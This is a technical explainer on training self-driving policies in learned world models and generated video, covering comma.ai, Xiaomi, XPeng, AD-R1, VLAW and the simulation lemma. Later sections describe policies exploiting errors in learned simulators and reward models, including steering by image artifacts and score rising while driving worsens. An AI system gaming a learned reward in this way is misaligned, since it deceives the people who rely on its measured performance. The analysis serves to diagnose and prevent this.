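In the table, the studies that let the policy act repeatedly in imagination use data from CARLA, while those that use data from real roads let it decide only once. This is probably because the world model has to be trained on examples of the mistakes that a freely acting policy makes. A half-trained policy can supply these in CARLA by crashing as often as necessary, but recordings of real traffic contain very few, which is why DreamerAD keeps its policy within a few metres of the human driver's trajectory.

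## Can a policy be trained on generated video?

A policy can learn to steer from generated video. The driver-assistance company comma.ai trained one on video from a learned model of real roads, and it passed all 24 lane-keeping tests in an unrelated simulator, where a policy trained only on recordings passed five. But comma.ai used imitation learning, and the evidence for reinforcement learning on generated video is weaker. When the carmaker Xiaomi tried it, collisions fell from about 12 to about 4 in 1,000 test scenes, but the test used the same video generator as the training.

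Unlike DreamerAD, these systems let the policy act again on the camera images that result from its last action. Because they output ordinary camera images, they also work for VLAs, whereas BEV-Warp does not.

### One cycle of training

The system in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), published in November, goes through these steps:

1. The policy receives the current camera images, the car's recent path and its speed, and outputs a planned trajectory.
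2. A controller converts the plan into driving commands. Xiaomi uses a linear quadratic regulator, which looks for commands that keep both the tracking error and the control effort small. A simple vehicle model then computes the car's next position.
3. The video world model generates what the cameras would see from there. Its inputs are the opening frames of a recording, a detailed map, the car's position, and the positions of all obstacles, moving or not.
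4. Fixed rules compute a reward from the map and the positions.
5. The new images go to the policy, and the cycle repeats. PPO uses the collected rollouts to update the policy.

Only the third step relies on a learned world model. This network mostly renders a situation that other software has already worked out, although the name "world model" suggests that it predicts what will happen. It does the same job as 3DGS in RAD, and it can also fill in surfaces that the recording car never saw. Xiaomi's generator can use 3DGS renderings as a guide, which keeps the recorded parts of the street stable, and complete the rest itself.

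This division of labour makes the shortage of recorded mistakes less serious, because a video model that receives every position as input only has to render what follows a wild swerve, while a latent world model has to predict it. Xiaomi still adds simulated crashes to the generator's training data.

The drawback is that the images may not match the obstacle list used to compute the reward. If the generator omits a cyclist on the list, the policy is penalized for hitting something that was not in its images. If the generator adds a car that is not on the list, braking for that car only reduces progress. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents another simulator of this kind, therefore requires the geometry to stay coherent across cameras, over long rollouts, and when the car reaches the same place by another route. It also requires the images to match the real car's cameras in number, calibration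 and pixel statistics, since the policy could otherwise respond to a generator artifact as if it were something on the road.

Long rollouts are difficult because a video generator learns from real past frames but in use continues from frames it generated itself, so small flaws can build up. Cloned policies have the same weakness. On nuScenes, the FID of Xiaomi's six-camera video was 19.6 over 21 frames and 58.9 over 211 frames (lower is better). The usual remedy, which resembles DAgger, is to have the generator continue from its own output during training while a second model corrects it. Xiaomi and XPeng both train their generators this way.

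The systems in this section divide the simulator's four jobs as follows:

| System | Ego vehicle | Other road users | Camera images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai, reprojection | Vehicle model | As recorded | Recorded images, warped to a new viewpoint | None; a network supplies target actions |
| comma.ai, world model | Vehicle model | Whatever appears in the generated video | Learned | None; a network supplies target actions |
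| Xiaomi | Controller and vehicle model | Positions supplied to the network | Learned | Rules applied to positions and map |
| XPeng | Computed by the simulator | Positions or paths supplied to the network | Learned | Not disclosed |

Rules can't score the driving in a video model that works without a list of positions, so another network has to judge it from the pixels. *ReSim* (2025) includes one, called Video2Reward, which processes each frame with a pretrained image model and outputs one number for the whole clip. It is trained to predict CARLA's infraction score, which falls for collisions, running red lights, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. All the training clips came from CARLA, so the network could easily misjudge realistic streets. Producing the labels also required a full simulator.

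### Learning to steer from a known future

Comma.ai develops openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for production cars. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained openpilot's steering policy in two kinds of simulator built from recorded drives.

The policy receives images from two cameras and outputs a desired turning curvature and acceleration. An image network extracts features, and a small transformer computes the action from the last two seconds of features. The image network is trained on recordings and then frozen, so only the transformer learns in simulation.

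The first simulator uses reprojection. It takes a recorded image and a depth map, which estimates how far away each pixel is. With those distances, software can work out where each point would appear from a slightly different position, and then fill in the gaps. This works for small shifts, but Goff and colleagues list several limits:

- The scene is static, so other drivers don't react to the policy.
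- Errors in the depth map and surfaces hidden from the camera leave visible flaws.
- Reflections and headlights look wrong from the new position, which is a serious problem at night.
- The simulated car usually has to stay within 4 metres of the recorded position.

The last limit matters most for braking and accelerating. A simulated car that drives 2 metres per second slower than the recorded one reaches the limit in two seconds.

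A policy trained on reprojected images can also learn to steer by their flaws and ignore the lane. The flaws grow as the car moves away from its recorded position, so their size and direction indicate how far it has strayed. Such a policy fails on a real road, where the camera images don't have these flaws.

Goff and colleagues counter this by limiting how much information the image network can pass on. They add random noise to its output during training, which caps the total at roughly 700 bits. For each number in the output, the cap is

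½·log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio),

so a number whose signal is three times as strong as the noise carries at most one bit. With so little capacity, the network has to keep what matters most for its training task, such as the lane and the car ahead, and has little room for subtle image flaws.

The second simulator is a video world model trained on up to 400,000 one-minute clips of real driving, or about 6,700 hours. At each step, a separate vehicle model computes the car's next position from the policy's action. The world model then generates the next frame from recent frames and the car's positions, including the new one. The vehicle model includes steering delay and wind, and varies both so that the policy does not depend on the car responding in one exact way.

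To limit the build-up of errors, Goff and colleagues add noise to the past frames in 30% of training samples but label those frames as clean, so the generator learns to produce a good frame from a slightly damaged history. They describe this step as essential.

#### Where the correct action comes from

Training a policy on generated video also requires a source for the actions it should have taken, because the images don't provide them. In DAgger, these come from an expert or a privileged teacher, while Comma.ai gets them from a network that is given information about the future.

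The world model has an extra output, the plan head, which learns from the paths human drivers took to predict the car's trajectory for the next ten seconds. If the plan head received only the past as input, it would drift like any cloned policy.

Goff and colleagues therefore also give the model one second of video and positions from later in the same recording, a method they call future anchoring. The model learns to generate frames and trajectories that connect the car's present position to the place where the human driver ended up.

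Suppose the human driver kept to the middle of the lane, and the policy has drifted half a metre to the left. The later clip shows the car back in the middle. The only plausible way to get there is a gentle curve to the right, so the plan head predicts that path. Running the vehicle model in reverse gives the curvature needed to follow the path, and this becomes the policy's training target for that moment.

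Comma.ai's companion post, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, compares how a model with future anchoring and one without it continue after a car is pushed half a metre to the left. It explains that past frames alone are not enough for the model to recover.

The plan head is useful only in training, because it needs a future clip that doesn't exist yet when a real car is driving. During training, many copies of the policy drive in parallel. At each step, the policy acts, the simulator returns a new image, and the plan head supplies the action that would lead back to the human's path. A central program then trains the policy to predict those actions from its own past images.

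This is closed-loop training in the strict sense, but it isn't reinforcement learning, because there is no reward and the policy never learns which of its actions led to better outcomes. It only learns to copy the plan head's outputs. The method can therefore teach a policy to return to human driving, but not to drive better than the recorded drivers.

Future anchoring also distorts the simulated world. In one of the paper's examples, the later clip shows the car past a junction, so the model turns the generated traffic light green. This is harmless when the aim is to copy the human's route, but it would probably harm reinforcement learning, because training has to include the bad results of the policy's choices, and an anchored model tends to generate a world in which everything ends well.

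#### The test results

Goff and colleagues tested three versions of the policy in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that was not used in training. In 24 scenarios, the car started slightly out of position and had to settle where a human driver would. In another 20, it had to complete a lane change. They also measured how closely each version's planned trajectory matched the human driver's on 1,500 unseen recordings.

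| Test | Trained on recordings only | Trained with reprojection | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in its lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error against human trajectories | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that best matched the recordings was by far the worst at driving. This is strong evidence that closed-loop training teaches a policy to recover from drift, and that comparing plans with recordings doesn't detect when a policy can't do this. The result is also more independent than most in this field, because MetaDrive's images come from neither of the simulators used in training.

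The results don't show that generated video is better than reprojection. Both versions passed nearly every test, so the tests were too easy to tell the two apart. The tests cover steering after small displacements, which reprojection already handles well. They don't measure larger movements, changes of speed or traffic that reacts, where a world model is supposed to do better. Comma.ai has put both versions into openpilot, where they steer real cars while a conventional cruise-control system handles the speed.

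In another check, Goff and colleagues instructed the world model to move the car half a metre sideways and used a separate network to measure the movement in the generated video. On average over 1,500 rollouts, the car moved in the right direction but by less than half a metre. A policy trained on such video is therefore shown its steering errors as smaller than they are.

### Reinforcement learning in Xiaomi's generated streets

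Xiaomi's experiment uses the full cycle described above, with a reward and PPO. The team gave an existing driving network a policy head that produces trajectories and a value head that estimates the return. Training adjusts the part of the network that generates actions. The advantage estimates blend predicted values with observed rewards, much as Dreamer does, but here the rewards come from rules.

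The reward at each step is a weighted sum of six terms:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Progress | Distance moved forwards in metres, limited to between −5 and 5, then divided by 5 |
| Drivable area | Based on how many of the car's four corners are on the road |
| Time to collision | 0 at three seconds or more, falling steadily to −1 at 1.5 seconds |
| Collision | −1 if the car's outline overlaps an obstacle, otherwise 0 |
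| Leaving the road | −1 if severe, otherwise 0 |
| Comfort | A penalty for exceeding limits on speed, acceleration, turning rate and jerk |

None of these terms depends on the generated images. In Xiaomi's notation, the time-to-collision term for a shortest time of t seconds is

−max( 0, min( 1, (3 − t)/1.5 ) ).

Suppose a step takes the car 4 metres forwards and leaves it 2.25 seconds from hitting a merging vehicle. Progress earns 0.8 and the time-to-collision term subtracts 0.5, for a total of 0.3 if the two have equal weight. If the car had slowed down, covering only 3 metres but staying more than three seconds from a collision, it would have earned 0.6. This reward therefore penalises the policy before any crash occurs, whereas RAD penalised only collisions and large deviations.

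As in IRL-VLA, a great deal depends on the weights, which *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* does not give.

The team built its training scenes from NAVSIM's training and validation recordings, and its test scenes from 1,000 recordings in NAVSIM's test set. It compared the new policy with two existing ones, DrivoR and ST-JEPA, that had no reinforcement learning in the generated world:

| Measure | DrivoR | ST-JEPA | After reinforcement learning |
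|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Scenes completed | 80.3% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Average progress | 81.0% | 84.7% | 84.5% |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.50 s | 0.61 s | 0.74 s |

None of the three policies left the road. Compared with ST-JEPA, the stronger of the two baselines, the trained policy collided a third as often and made almost the same progress, so slower driving alone does not explain its lower collision rate.

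#### Twelve collisions against four

The percentages correspond to about 12 collisions for ST-JEPA and 4 for the trained policy. Because these counts are small, their 95% ranges are wide and overlap, at roughly 6 to 21 collisions per 1,000 scenes for ST-JEPA and 1 to 10 for the trained policy if each count is treated as a random sample.

Both policies drove the same scenes, so they can be compared scene by scene. Only scenes where exactly one of them crashed help show which drives better. If the two policies never crashed in the same scene, the split is 12 to 4 in the trained policy's favor, and two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. If ST-JEPA also crashed in all four scenes where the trained policy did, the split is 8 to 0, and the chance is below 1%. The published totals aren't enough to determine which case applies. The fall in collisions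 is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The rise in completed scenes is weaker evidence. It amounts to 11 scenes in 1,000, and two equally good policies tested on separate samples of scenes would differ by that much about one time in five. The two baselines differ by about 15 percentage points, so the choice of starting policy affected completion far more than reinforcement learning did.

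#### A test in the training environment

The test scenes were new, but the same video generator produced the images for both training and testing. Only the trained policy had practised on this generator's output, so some of its advantage over the baselines may come from adapting to generated images. That part would disappear on a real camera feed. Comma.ai avoided this problem by testing in MetaDrive.

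Scoring the trained policy on NAVSIM's real images would help separate the two effects, but the published results don't include this. Xiaomi's reported PDMS of 95.3 on NAVSIM's navtest split comes from a different planner, which takes the world model's internal features as an extra input and scored 94.9 without them. This small gain comes from a better representation of the scene, as in WorldRFT, so it isn't evidence about training on generated video.

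Some of the difference between the trained policy and ST-JEPA could also come from the policy's redesigned output, for which the paper cites both DrivoR and ST-JEPA as the basis. Comparing the training method with ReCogDrive's, which uses no generated video, on the same policy would show how much the video contributes.

In one of two scenes Xiaomi uses to illustrate the results, the trained policy approaches a junction without traffic lights and adjusts its speed four seconds before a merging car reaches the point of conflict. ST-JEPA brakes too late and hits the car. Closed-loop training should produce this kind of early response.

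In the other scene, a parked vehicle blocks the lane. The trained policy drives around it. ST-JEPA waits behind it, and another car hits ST-JEPA from behind. The crash suggests that the other vehicles follow fixed paths, and the paper describes no model of how they react. If so, the policy may learn the same false lesson as in RAD, to keep clear of cars that cannot brake. The baseline had only about 12 collisions in total, so even a few of this type would account for much of the reported improvement.

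### XPeng's virtual cities

XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, uses generated video on a larger scale but has published less about the results. XPENG (2026) announced in April that it was already using its X-World model in its production workflow, including for online reinforcement learning. The November report *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes the current version.

The training loop is similar to Xiaomi's. A rollout starts from a recorded location and an initial state of the car. The policy receives images from seven cameras and outputs an action or a trajectory. The simulator computes the car's new state, and the world model generates the next images from that state, the earlier images and a description of the scene. The description specifies the other vehicles, lanes, kerbs, road markings, traffic lights and weather, and engineers can change each separately. One recorded junction can therefore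 supply many left turns, each with the other cars in different places.

Video models usually generate several frames at once, so in closed-loop training a policy's correction can come too late to affect them. X-World 1.6 generates blocks of eight frames. At ten frames a second, for example, waiting for a whole block would delay a correction by 0.8 seconds. To avoid this, X-World 1.6 can regenerate the current block after every new action and pass on only the next frame. The block becomes a fixed part of the history once the model has passed on all eight frames.

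To keep the street the same when the car takes a new route, XPeng's engineers also give the generator a reference for the fixed surroundings, which can be a 3DGS reconstruction, a point cloud or a set of photographs. For the 3DGS version, they made about a million training pairs. In each pair, the reference shows the street from a different path, and the target is the real video from the original path. This teaches the generator to take buildings and road layout from the reference while following the car's own motion.

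Another part of the training addresses the fault that comma.ai measured, where the video doesn't fully follow the car's commands. A separate network estimates the car's motion from the generated frames, and reinforcement learning gives the world model a higher reward when that estimate matches the requested motion. This step doesn't change the driving policy.

The most useful evidence about X-World 1.6 as a training environment is XPeng's comparison of the trajectories that a policy planned from generated and from real video. If generated video is a good substitute for real video, the two trajectories should match. The average distance between their end points was 20.9% smaller with version 1.6 than with version 1.0, and the share of cases in which the end points were within 2 metres of each other rose by 9.4 percentage points. XPeng reports only these changes, so the remaining error could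 still be large.

Reviewers also checked whether the simulator could reproduce known driving failures. Version 1.6 did this better than version 1.0 in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. These figures only compare the two versions, so they don't measure how often either one reproduced the failure.

X-World 1.6 can run for more than 30 seconds, but it may not restore parts of the scene correctly after they have been out of view for a long time. Contradictory inputs, such as a vehicle path that jumps, can also make the video jump. In policy training, a long rollout may therefore stop matching the street it started in.

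The report gives little detail about how XPeng trains its own policy. It cites *RoXDrive* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) as a public example of the method, not as a description of XPeng's in-house setup. The two are closely related, since several of *RoXDrive*'s authors also worked on X-World 1.6. *RoXDrive* aims for what its subtitle calls "action-faithful rollouts", meaning video that follows the policy's actions.

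RoXDrive trains the policy on rollouts from a frozen world model. Because the world model does not change between updates, a rising reward reflects a change in the policy. The reward covers safety, progress, comfort and lane centring. The centring term rewards the policy for correcting small drifts before they become dangerous, the same behaviour comma.ai teaches by imitation.

*X-World 1.6* gives no measured gains for RoXDrive or for XPeng's own policy. It reports that the in-house training runs from start to finish and that the company's road testers noticed better driving.

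## What goes wrong when a policy is optimised against a learned model?

Reinforcement learning against a learned model can make a driving policy worse. In *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a policy's PDMS on NAVSIM fell from 88.1 to 85.3 after it was trained with a world model that had learned only from safe driving. When synthetic crashes were added to the world model's training data, reinforcement learning raised the score from 88.1 to 89.1.

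### Why training finds the errors

Any learned model overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates the value of others. When the model is used only for prediction, these errors often do little harm because they are small on average and partly cancel out. They matter more when a policy is trained against the model, because each update makes actions with a high predicted value more likely, whether those actions are good or the model overrates them. Overrated actions therefore become more common as training goes on, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

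Suppose 64 plans for a scene are equally good, and the model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average error is about zero, but the highest score is too high by about 0.23 on average. With 1,000 plans, it is too high by about 0.32, so searching over more plans increases the overestimate.

A learned model's errors are also largest for actions that are rare in the training data. Suppose one recorded moment in a thousand contains a sharp swerve, and the model predicts the wrong outcome for half of these. That adds only 0.0005 to its average error rate, which would be hard to notice in an ordinary accuracy test. But if the wrong outcomes earn a high reward, the policy learns to swerve, and the model then predicts the wrong outcome for half of the policy's actions.

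### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how far a model's errors can distort the predicted return of a policy. Let V be the policy's expected return in the real world and V̂ its expected return in the model, from the same starting state. Assume the rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ no return can exceed 1/(1−γ). The model's only error is in its next-state probabilities, which are off by up to ε in total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any event. An ε of 0.001 roughly means that the model gets one step in 1,000 wrong.

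Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ from any state. After one step, there are two possibilities. With probability at most ε, the model's next state is wrong, which changes the remaining return by at most 1/(1−γ). Otherwise the next state is right, and the remaining returns differ by at most D. Discounting both by one step gives

D ≤ γ·[ ε/(1−γ) + D ],

and solving for D gives

D ≤ γε/(1−γ)².

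For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9, against a maximum return of 100. So even if a model is right 99.9% of the time, its estimate of a policy's return can be off by about a tenth of the maximum. The square appears because one early error can spoil every later step, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for cloned policies.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the standard bound is too loose for larger errors, because it keeps adding new errors to rollouts that have already gone wrong. Counting only the first error in each rollout gives γε / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−ε))], which never exceeds the maximum return:

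| Error per step, ε | Standard bound | Counting only the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 |

Even with the tighter count, a model with an error rate of 1% per step can be wrong about half of the return. Errors in the reward are less serious in this analysis because they don't alter the states that follow. A reward that is off by 0.001 at every step changes the return by at most 0.1.

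The lemma applies to a fixed policy. For a policy optimised in the model, the possible loss doubles, as *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) shows for a related setting. The model's estimate may be 9.9 too low for the best available policy and 9.9 too high for a worse one, so training could select a policy that is 19.8 worse than the best.

All these figures assume that ε holds in every situation the policy reaches. Developers usually measure a model's error on recorded driving, but training then moves the policy towards situations where the error may be much larger. A more careful proof can't remove this problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from how the model learns, and proposes a minimax objective, which targets the worst case instead of the average.

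### What short rollouts hide

The simplest protection is to stop each rollout early. With ε at 0.001, the reward at step t can be off by at most t × 0.001. The total error over 16 steps is therefore at most 0.136, which is less than 1% of the maximum of 16.

But ending a rollout early also removes later events from the reward. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards stationary traffic 110 metres ahead. After a three-second rollout at constant speed, it is 20 metres from the last vehicle and hasn't hit anything. The car needs about 75 metres to stop under hard braking, so a crash is certain, but the rollout includes no penalty for it.

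A value function can account for consequences after the imagined episode ends only if it has learned that this state is hopeless, and if it learned from the same model, it may share the model's errors. In Crisp-Drive, imagined episodes worked best at 4.5 seconds, a compromise between capturing late consequences and limiting prediction errors, which grow over time.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues handled this trade-off by using a crude model only for the near future. They generated extra training examples by moving the car along alternative trajectories while the other vehicles kept their original paths. These examples are wrong as soon as another driver would have reacted, so the team used them only to train the short-term reward estimate and relied on ordinary rollouts for the long-term value. They proved that the method still converges to the correct values under certain assumptions.

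### A world model without crashes

In driving, the errors tend to be optimistic, because the recordings contain almost no crashes. Yan and colleagues found that a standard model might show a pedestrian vanishing when the planned trajectory led into them, or grass turning into asphalt when the trajectory crossed a lawn.

The reason is statistical. In the recordings, the space that the car drove into was nearly always free, because the driver had checked. The car's path is therefore good evidence that nobody was standing in it. A network that learns to predict recorded futures will pick up this correlation, which improves its predictions as long as a careful human chose the path. The correlation no longer holds when a half-trained policy chooses the path.

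The resulting videos can look convincing. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that videos of abnormal manoeuvres from two well-known models, Vista and Drive-WM, have been offered as evidence of counterfactual reasoning, the ability to predict what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Such a video shows that the model can render the manoeuvre, but not that the manoeuvre would have ended that way.

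Errors that make pedestrians vanish from the learned model's predictions are about the worst possible for reinforcement learning, because a plan that drives through a queue of pedestrians then makes good progress and receives the full reward.

### AD-R1 and its synthetic crashes

AD-R1, from the University of Macau, the carmaker Li Auto and other institutions, tries to correct this optimism in the training data. It builds on I²-World, a world model that divides the space around the car into cubes 0.4 metres wide. The model takes two seconds of history and a planned trajectory, and predicts what will occupy each cube over the next three seconds.

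The team produced crashes by editing recordings from nuScenes:

1. Software picks a target for the car to hit or enter. This can be a point just off the road, a static object such as a barrier, or the place another road user will reach at constant speed.
2. It bends the car's path towards the target. At step k of K, the new position is a blend of where momentum would take the car and where a direct line to the target would take it, and the second has a weight of (k/K)². Over six half-second steps, the weight grows from 3% to 25% at the third step and 100% at the last, so the car drifts into the crash without a sudden jerk.
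3. It recomputes the recorded surroundings from the car's new positions. The barrier stays where it was, and the car now runs into it.

The third step uses geometry but no crash physics. Other drivers don't brake or swerve, and the car passes into the obstacle without an impact. The model can learn from this that the obstacle doesn't disappear, but not what happens after contact.

Of the 1,800 such clips in the pool, 40% are collisions with moving road users, 30% are collisions with static objects, and 30% are departures from the road. During training, one sample in five comes from this pool. Yan and colleagues also changed the network to emphasise the part of the scene along the planned path, and added a penalty for predicting the car off its plan. Without that penalty, the model could predict that the car moves out of the way instead of crashing.

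#### Does the model predict failures?

The team tested the model on another 450 clips with dangerous trajectories. They measured intersection over union, which is the volume that the predicted and true objects share as a percentage of the total volume they cover.

| World model | Whole scene | Around the car's path | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME, safe data only | 21.0 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
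| I²-World, safe data only | 30.9 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| AD-R1's model | 40.2 | 45.9 | 25.1 |

Compared with I²-World, accuracy more than doubled around the car's path, where a vanishing obstacle matters most. But the test clips appear to come from the same editing process as the training clips, so some of the gain may come from training on similar edits. The test also contains no real crashes. The improved model scored 25.1 for other road users, which means it still often misplaces or distorts them.

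#### Does the policy drive better?

For each recorded scene, the policy samples a group of plans, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and rules score the predicted cubes. The largest penalties are −20 for a collision, −15 for too little clearance overhead and −10 for driving off the road. GRPO then raises the probability of the better plans, while an imitation term keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy makes one decision per scene, so this isn't strictly closed-loop training, although the paper's title uses the term.

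With DiffusionDrive, an imitation-trained planner, as the starting policy, the results on NAVSIM were:

| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 88.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a standard world model | 85.3 |
| With synthetic crashes added | 89.1 |
| With the changes to the network as well | 89.3 |
| With the full reward as well | 89.8 |

The synthetic crashes account for most of the recovery. The method also raised the score of ReCogDrive, the larger planner with a vision-language model, from 86.5 after imitation to 91.9. Yan and colleagues list 90.8 for ReCogDrive's own reinforcement learning, which used NAVSIM's exact score. So in this setting, a learned model that includes failures can at least match the exact scorer as a source of reward.

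The paper's abstract claims a substantial reduction in safety violations, but DiffusionDrive mainly improved at staying on the road and driving further, even though the world model had learned about crashes. Its drivable area score rose from 96.2 to 97.5 and its progress score from 82.2 to 84.8, while its collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.5. In the supplement to the conference version, *AD-R1* (2026), the collision rate is 1.8% before training and 1.6% after.

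The supplement also varies the share of synthetic clips:

| Synthetic share of training samples | Accuracy around the car's path | Accuracy for the whole scene | PDMS of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 21.0 | 85.3 |
| 10% | 38.1 | 35.4 | 88.2 |
| 20% | 45.9 | 40.2 | 89.8 |
| 50% | 46.1 | 38.5 | 87.4 |

The starting policy scored 88.1, so only the 20% mixture clearly improved it. With 50%, the model predicted failures slightly better than with 20%, but the policy ended up worse than it began. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the simplified physics of the synthetic clips. A model trained on so many crashes might also predict them where none would occur, which would teach the policy to avoid safe plans. Either way, predicting failures well is not enough. The mixture also needs tuning, and the team appears to have tuned it on the benchmark it reports.

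The accuracy figures in the first row are identical to DOME's, but the main paper attributes the 85.3 to I²-World. It is therefore unclear which of the two models caused the drop, and how much of the later improvement came from the synthetic data alone.

### Other sources of failures

Xiaomi collected crashes on a larger scale for its video generator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* lists 37,000 clips from simulation engines, 29,000 from other video generators and 12,000 from public media, including real collisions. In some clips from the CARLA simulator, software disturbs the car's own driving, and in others it adds a nearby vehicle that drives erratically. For the generated clips, the team checked each prompt for plausible reaction times and braking distances, then reviewed the videos by hand. That review matters because a video generator trained mostly on normal footage may also be optimistic.

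The 78,000 clips make up about 0.6% of the 12.6 million in the training set, and Xiaomi uses them in the first two training stages but not the last. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* gives examples as evidence that the clips help, such as a generated video in which the car hits the vehicle ahead, but it includes no comparison with a generator trained without them. Optimism is less dangerous in this system than in AD-R1, because rules compute the collision penalty from the positions of the vehicles, whatever the video shows.

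Another option is to give the policy failures directly, without relying on a learned model to judge them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this with NegWAM (*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, 2026). They first tried sampling failures from the policy, but eight samples for the same scene differed by only 2 centimetres on average. So they searched a fixed set of 16,000 trajectories for ones that stay within a metre of the human driver's on average but score zero in NAVSIM, for example because they clip a kerb.

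Training then pushes the policy's plan away from these trajectories. If a dangerous trajectory lies a metres from the human's and d metres from the policy's plan, the loss is

max( 0, 0.9a − d ).

If a dangerous trajectory is 0.8 metres from the human's, a plan 0.5 metres from the dangerous one incurs a loss of 0.22, and a plan more than 0.72 metres from it incurs none. A plan that matches the human's exactly is as far from the dangerous trajectory as the human's is, so this loss never conflicts with perfect imitation. The network also learns to evaluate whether a given trajectory suits the scene.

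NegWAM scored 40.4 on navhard, about 4% more than the best comparable system, and 93.3 on navtest, against 92.9. On HUGSIM, which was not used in its training, it reached an HD-Score of 30.6, while the similar model DriveWAM reached 27.2. The gains are modest, but the method leaves little room for exploitation because the dangerous trajectories are fixed and an exact scorer labelled them in advance. The drawback is that the policy never tries new actions, so it never experiences their consequences.

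### Pessimism where models disagree

A general remedy from reinforcement learning research is to train several models on the same data and distrust them where they disagree. The policy then receives the average prediction minus a penalty for the spread:

pessimistic value = mean − κ × standard deviation,

where κ sets the degree of caution. Suppose five models predict returns of 8, 8, 9, 8 and 7 for braking, and 13, 4, 11, 3 and 14 for a swerve. The swerve has the higher mean, at 9 against 8. With κ = 1, though, braking is worth 7.4 and the swerve only 4.4, so training favours braking.

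The method works when errors differ from model to model. This is doubtful for driving, because all the models would learn from the same crash-free recordings. If the pedestrian vanishes in all five predictions, the spread is small and the penalty has no effect.

There is also little evidence for ensembles in large driving models. The survey *World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites UMBRELLA, a 2021 method that combines uncertainty-aware offline reinforcement learning with planning, but the recent systems described above rely on other safeguards. Compute is a likely reason, since an ensemble of five video world models needs roughly five times as much of it for training and prediction as a single model.

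### Refreshing the model on the policy's own mistakes

A more direct way to handle the changing value of ε is to record what the new policy does and retrain the model on that data. Dreamer does this automatically when it has a simulator. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did it with a real robot arm, on tasks such as stacking blocks, scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard.

They started from a VLA called π0.5 and a pretrained video world model. Each round has four steps:

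1. The robot attempts each type of task 50 times, and a person labels every attempt as a success or a failure.
2. The world model trains on these attempts, mixed with its original data so that it doesn't forget other situations.
3. The policy acts inside the updated world model, which produces 500 imagined attempts per task. A vision-language model, itself fine-tuned on the real labels, judges which ones succeeded.
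4. The policy trains to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

To check for optimism, Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences in the world model and compared the outcomes with what had really happened:

| World model fine-tuned on | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
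| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

The model trained on demonstrations predicted success for more than half of the attempts that failed, the same fault that Yan and colleagues found in driving. After training on the policy's own attempts, it made this error only once. It also began to predict failure for a few attempts that succeeded, but this error is much less harmful for this method because each missed success only means one fewer training example.

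After two rounds, the policy's success rate had risen by 39.2 percentage points. A version trained on the same number of real attempts without a world model did 11.6 points worse, so most of the gain, roughly 28 points, came from real practice and the rest from attempts simulated in the world model.

This remedy has the best support so far but is the hardest to transfer to cars. When a robot arm drops a scoop, someone can pick it up, but a driving policy's failures are collisions, and no company can collect 50 of them per situation on public roads. Recordings of safety-driver takeovers are a partial substitute, but they show the human's recovery instead of the crash. The obvious alternative is to let the policy fail in a simulator that doesn't share the world model's errors, but the world model was learned to avoid needing such a simulator.

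In CoPhy, Wu and colleagues froze the world model during reinforcement learning, warning that training could collapse if the model changed along with the policy. This doesn't conflict with VLAW, where real outcomes correct the model between rounds, because CoPhy receives no new real outcomes. Any change to its model would come from the policy's own training signal.

### When the score rises and the driving gets worse

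A policy can exploit a reward model in the same way. The model's score can keep rising during training while true driving quality first improves and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

A formula that Guo and colleagues use to justify their method shows how this happens. Suppose training maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the starting policy. The optimal policy then multiplies each plan's original probability by exp(predicted reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β allows larger changes.

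In an invented example, 89.9% of the starting policy's plans are ordinary, with a true score of 0.8, 10% are better, with a true score of 0.9, and 0.1% are dangerous, with a true score of 0. The reward model scores the first two groups correctly but gives the dangerous plans a 1.

| Penalty strength β | Share of dangerous plans | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
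| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 18% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 58% | 0.96 | 0.37 |

Mild optimisation against a learned reward model improves the driving, because good plans become more common before dangerous ones become common enough to matter. With further optimisation, the learned score keeps improving while the driving becomes disastrous. A reward model that is wrong about one plan in a thousand is enough to cause this.

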